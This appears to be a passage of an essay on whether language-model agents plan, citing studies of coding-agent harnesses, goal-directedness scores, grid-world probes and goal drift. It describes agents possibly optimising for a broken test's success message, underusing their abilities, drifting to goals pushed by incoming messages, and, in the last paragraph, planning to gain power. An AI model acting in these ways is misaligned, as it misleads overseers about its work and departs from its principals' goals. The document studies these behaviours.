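1. The harness gives the model the request, a list of files and a description of the available tools.
2. The model asks to read the file that calculates arrival times and to run the company's tests. The harness does this and adds the results to the model's input.
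3. The model writes that the software divides by the number of open bridges, which is now zero. It considers two repairs. Deleting the calculation would stop the crash, but customers would no longer get an arrival time. Adding a special case for zero would stop the crash and keep the arrival times.
4. The model requests the special case. The harness edits the file and runs the tests again.
5. One test fails because another file relied on the old calculation. The model changes that file too.
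6. All the tests pass, and the model reports that it has finished.

In step 3, the agent uses a world model to predict what each repair would do before making either. The test results in step 5 instead show what an edit has already done. An agent that made random edits until the tests passed would get the same kind of feedback without predicting anything.

The harness can also supply the world model. Suppose it makes a separate copy of the software for each proposed edit, tests every copy, and installs only the edit that works best. The copies serve the same purpose as AlphaZero's simulator, because testing them shows what each edit would do to the real software. The whole system plans, even if the language model only suggests edits that look plausible.

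The agent's objective in this example is to stop the crash while keeping the arrival times. An experimenter could check this by telling the agent that the company will soon stop giving customers arrival times. Deleting the calculation would then be the simpler repair, and an agent that chooses by outcomes should switch to it.

The experimenter could also break the testing program so that it reports success whatever the code does. An agent whose goal is working software should stop relying on the tests once it learns this, just as a rat presses a lever less when pressing no longer affects its food. If the agent still stops as soon as it receives a success message, it may be acting out of habit, or it may be planning very well to get that message.

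Harnesses also help agents stick to their plans. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the harness may save a list of the remaining steps and return it to the model later. The harness may also give parts of the job to other models. If the agent lost track of the job after an engineer deleted the list, that would show its coherence depended partly on the harness.

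Some harnesses include a planner. Salman and colleagues describe a method called Reasoning via Planning, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible steps and a language model to predict the result of each. The design is close to MuZero's, with a language model in place of the network that predicts hidden states.

A more elaborate harness doesn't always produce a better agent. Salman and colleagues gave 100 tasks to OpenClaw and to NanoBot, an agent with a simpler harness. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 23 tasks that the researchers monitored more closely, each completed 26%, but OpenClaw typically took about three times as long and used 19 times as much peak memory. The comparison covers complete systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the harness.

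### Measuring whether models use their abilities

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

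GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀).

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R\* is the result the model could get by fully using its abilities. The researchers estimate R\* by testing the model on each part of the task separately.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures less well, and could average only 16 centimetres, would score 1 if its towers averaged 16.

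The measurements in this task contained random errors of about 10% of a block's height, so a careful model would repeat them. Measuring an 8-centimetre block and a 9-centimetre block once each would put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each would reduce this to about 5%.

In a second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The final task combined measuring, dividing and building.

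Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without remeasuring.

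Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall may have been due to chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, so it might stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity as well as a tall tower. The scores are also weak evidence about current agents. All eight models have since been superseded, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

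### Behaviour and internal maps in a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied the behaviour and internal activity of a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grids 7 to 15 squares wide, with anything from no obstacles to a full maze. The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids but was right only 67% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on memorised layouts.

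The researchers then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, much as a rat keeps pressing a lever out of habit. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the goal in its instructions.

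To find out whether mistakes came from a poor world model, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity before it reasoned. The probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right areas but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The agent may therefore have been moving sensibly toward a slightly wrong estimate of the goal's position.

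This figure probably overstates the link between the model's mistakes and its map, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid, so many mistakes would match an inaccurate map by chance. The evidence that the model uses its map is also weaker than for the Sokoban network. When Arghal and colleagues replaced part of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if they did this at every layer at once. They leave open whether the maps and plans they decoded cause the agent's behaviour.

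### Reactive agents and mistaken predictions

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. It describes most current AI systems as "fundamentally reactive" because they respond to prompts, depend on goals from outside, and struggle to keep those goals over long periods.

This disagreement is partly about definitions, since Carlsmith doesn't require a planner to invent its own goals or keep them between tasks. The claim that agents struggle with long tasks is a more direct challenge, but the survey draws on earlier studies, and METR's time horizons show that agents have improved quickly.

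Other critics focus on the world model. Salman and colleagues cite tests in which language models had trouble keeping track of what an action requires and what it changes. An agent with this weakness might delete a database before copying it, because it failed to predict that the copy would then be impossible. Some of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so those results are poor evidence of how often current agents make such mistakes. An agent that compares outcomes using bad predictions is still planning. The problem would be more serious if the agent wrote predictions only because its training examples contained them and then ignored them when it acted.

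### Drifting from a goal

An agent can also start with a plan for one goal and gradually begin to serve another, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having agents manage a simulated fund. In one version, the agent had to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to making a profit. Many agents continued their earlier behaviour after the switch.

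The agents may have drifted because their original instructions were far back in the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the first phase with a long message that repeated a single token. The agents drifted less than they did when the researchers kept the other messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. The researchers concluded that agents drift mainly because they continue patterns in the conversation. Continuing patterns is close to what GPT-3 learned to do, and it is more like habit than planning.

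Menon and colleagues repeated the tests on newer models. They measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T,

where A is the money in investments that fit the agent's goal, M is the money in those that don't, and T is the total budget. If an agent should be pursuing profit but has $40 in profitable shares and $60 in environmental ones, its drift is 0.6. A score of 0 means that it is following its goal completely.

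The agents had to pursue profit for 30 steps while receiving messages that urged them to protect the environment. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, drifted from this goal, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift. The original finding therefore no longer holds in its simplest form.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning generally drifted further. Models with written reasoning drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder test with a longer first phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models mostly identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited.

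Their failure to sell illustrates weak execution coherence. The agents seem to have known their goal but carried out only part of the plan. However, some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly once the researchers explicitly told it to use its whole budget, including shares it already held.

The effect also depended on the task. When agents had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered completely after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Models released since these experiments may resist inherited drift better. The result still matters for agents that delegate work or resume a job from stored notes, because they often begin with text that another model wrote.

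### Which language-model systems plan

A bare language model, which answers without written reasoning or tools, does some planning over short stretches of text. The experiments with rhymes and with "an accountant" are good evidence of this, because changing the models' representation of a later word changed what they wrote. There is no comparable evidence that such a model chooses its answers for their effects on readers. For most purposes, asking what text usually comes next predicts its answers better than asking what goal they serve.

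A reasoning model can plan much more fully, because it can describe several options, predict their results and choose between them in writing. This writing counts as planning only when it affects the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not follow its own advice to measure the blocks again, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed written reasoning to adopt a new goal. Since Carlsmith requires planning only in some circumstances, capable reasoning models probably qualify, but any particular answer may not have come from a plan.

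Tool-using agents are the clearest case. A coding agent meets both parts of the definition when it predicts what different repairs would do, picks one, tests it and revises its approach. It still qualifies even if its plans are poor or text from another agent diverts it from its goal, since people also make bad predictions and abandon their plans. An agent whose harness only repeats a fixed list of commands would not qualify, even if its developers sold it as a coding agent.

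Tool-using agents are also closer to strategic awareness than AlphaZero or a self-driving car. A language model has learned a lot about computers, money and organisations, and in an agent the same network helps to choose the actions. The delivery robot stored its information about the bridge's control room in a part that had no influence on its route, but a language-model agent has no such barrier. Even so, an agent repairing the scheduling software could know everything it needs to plan how to gain power and never consider such a plan.
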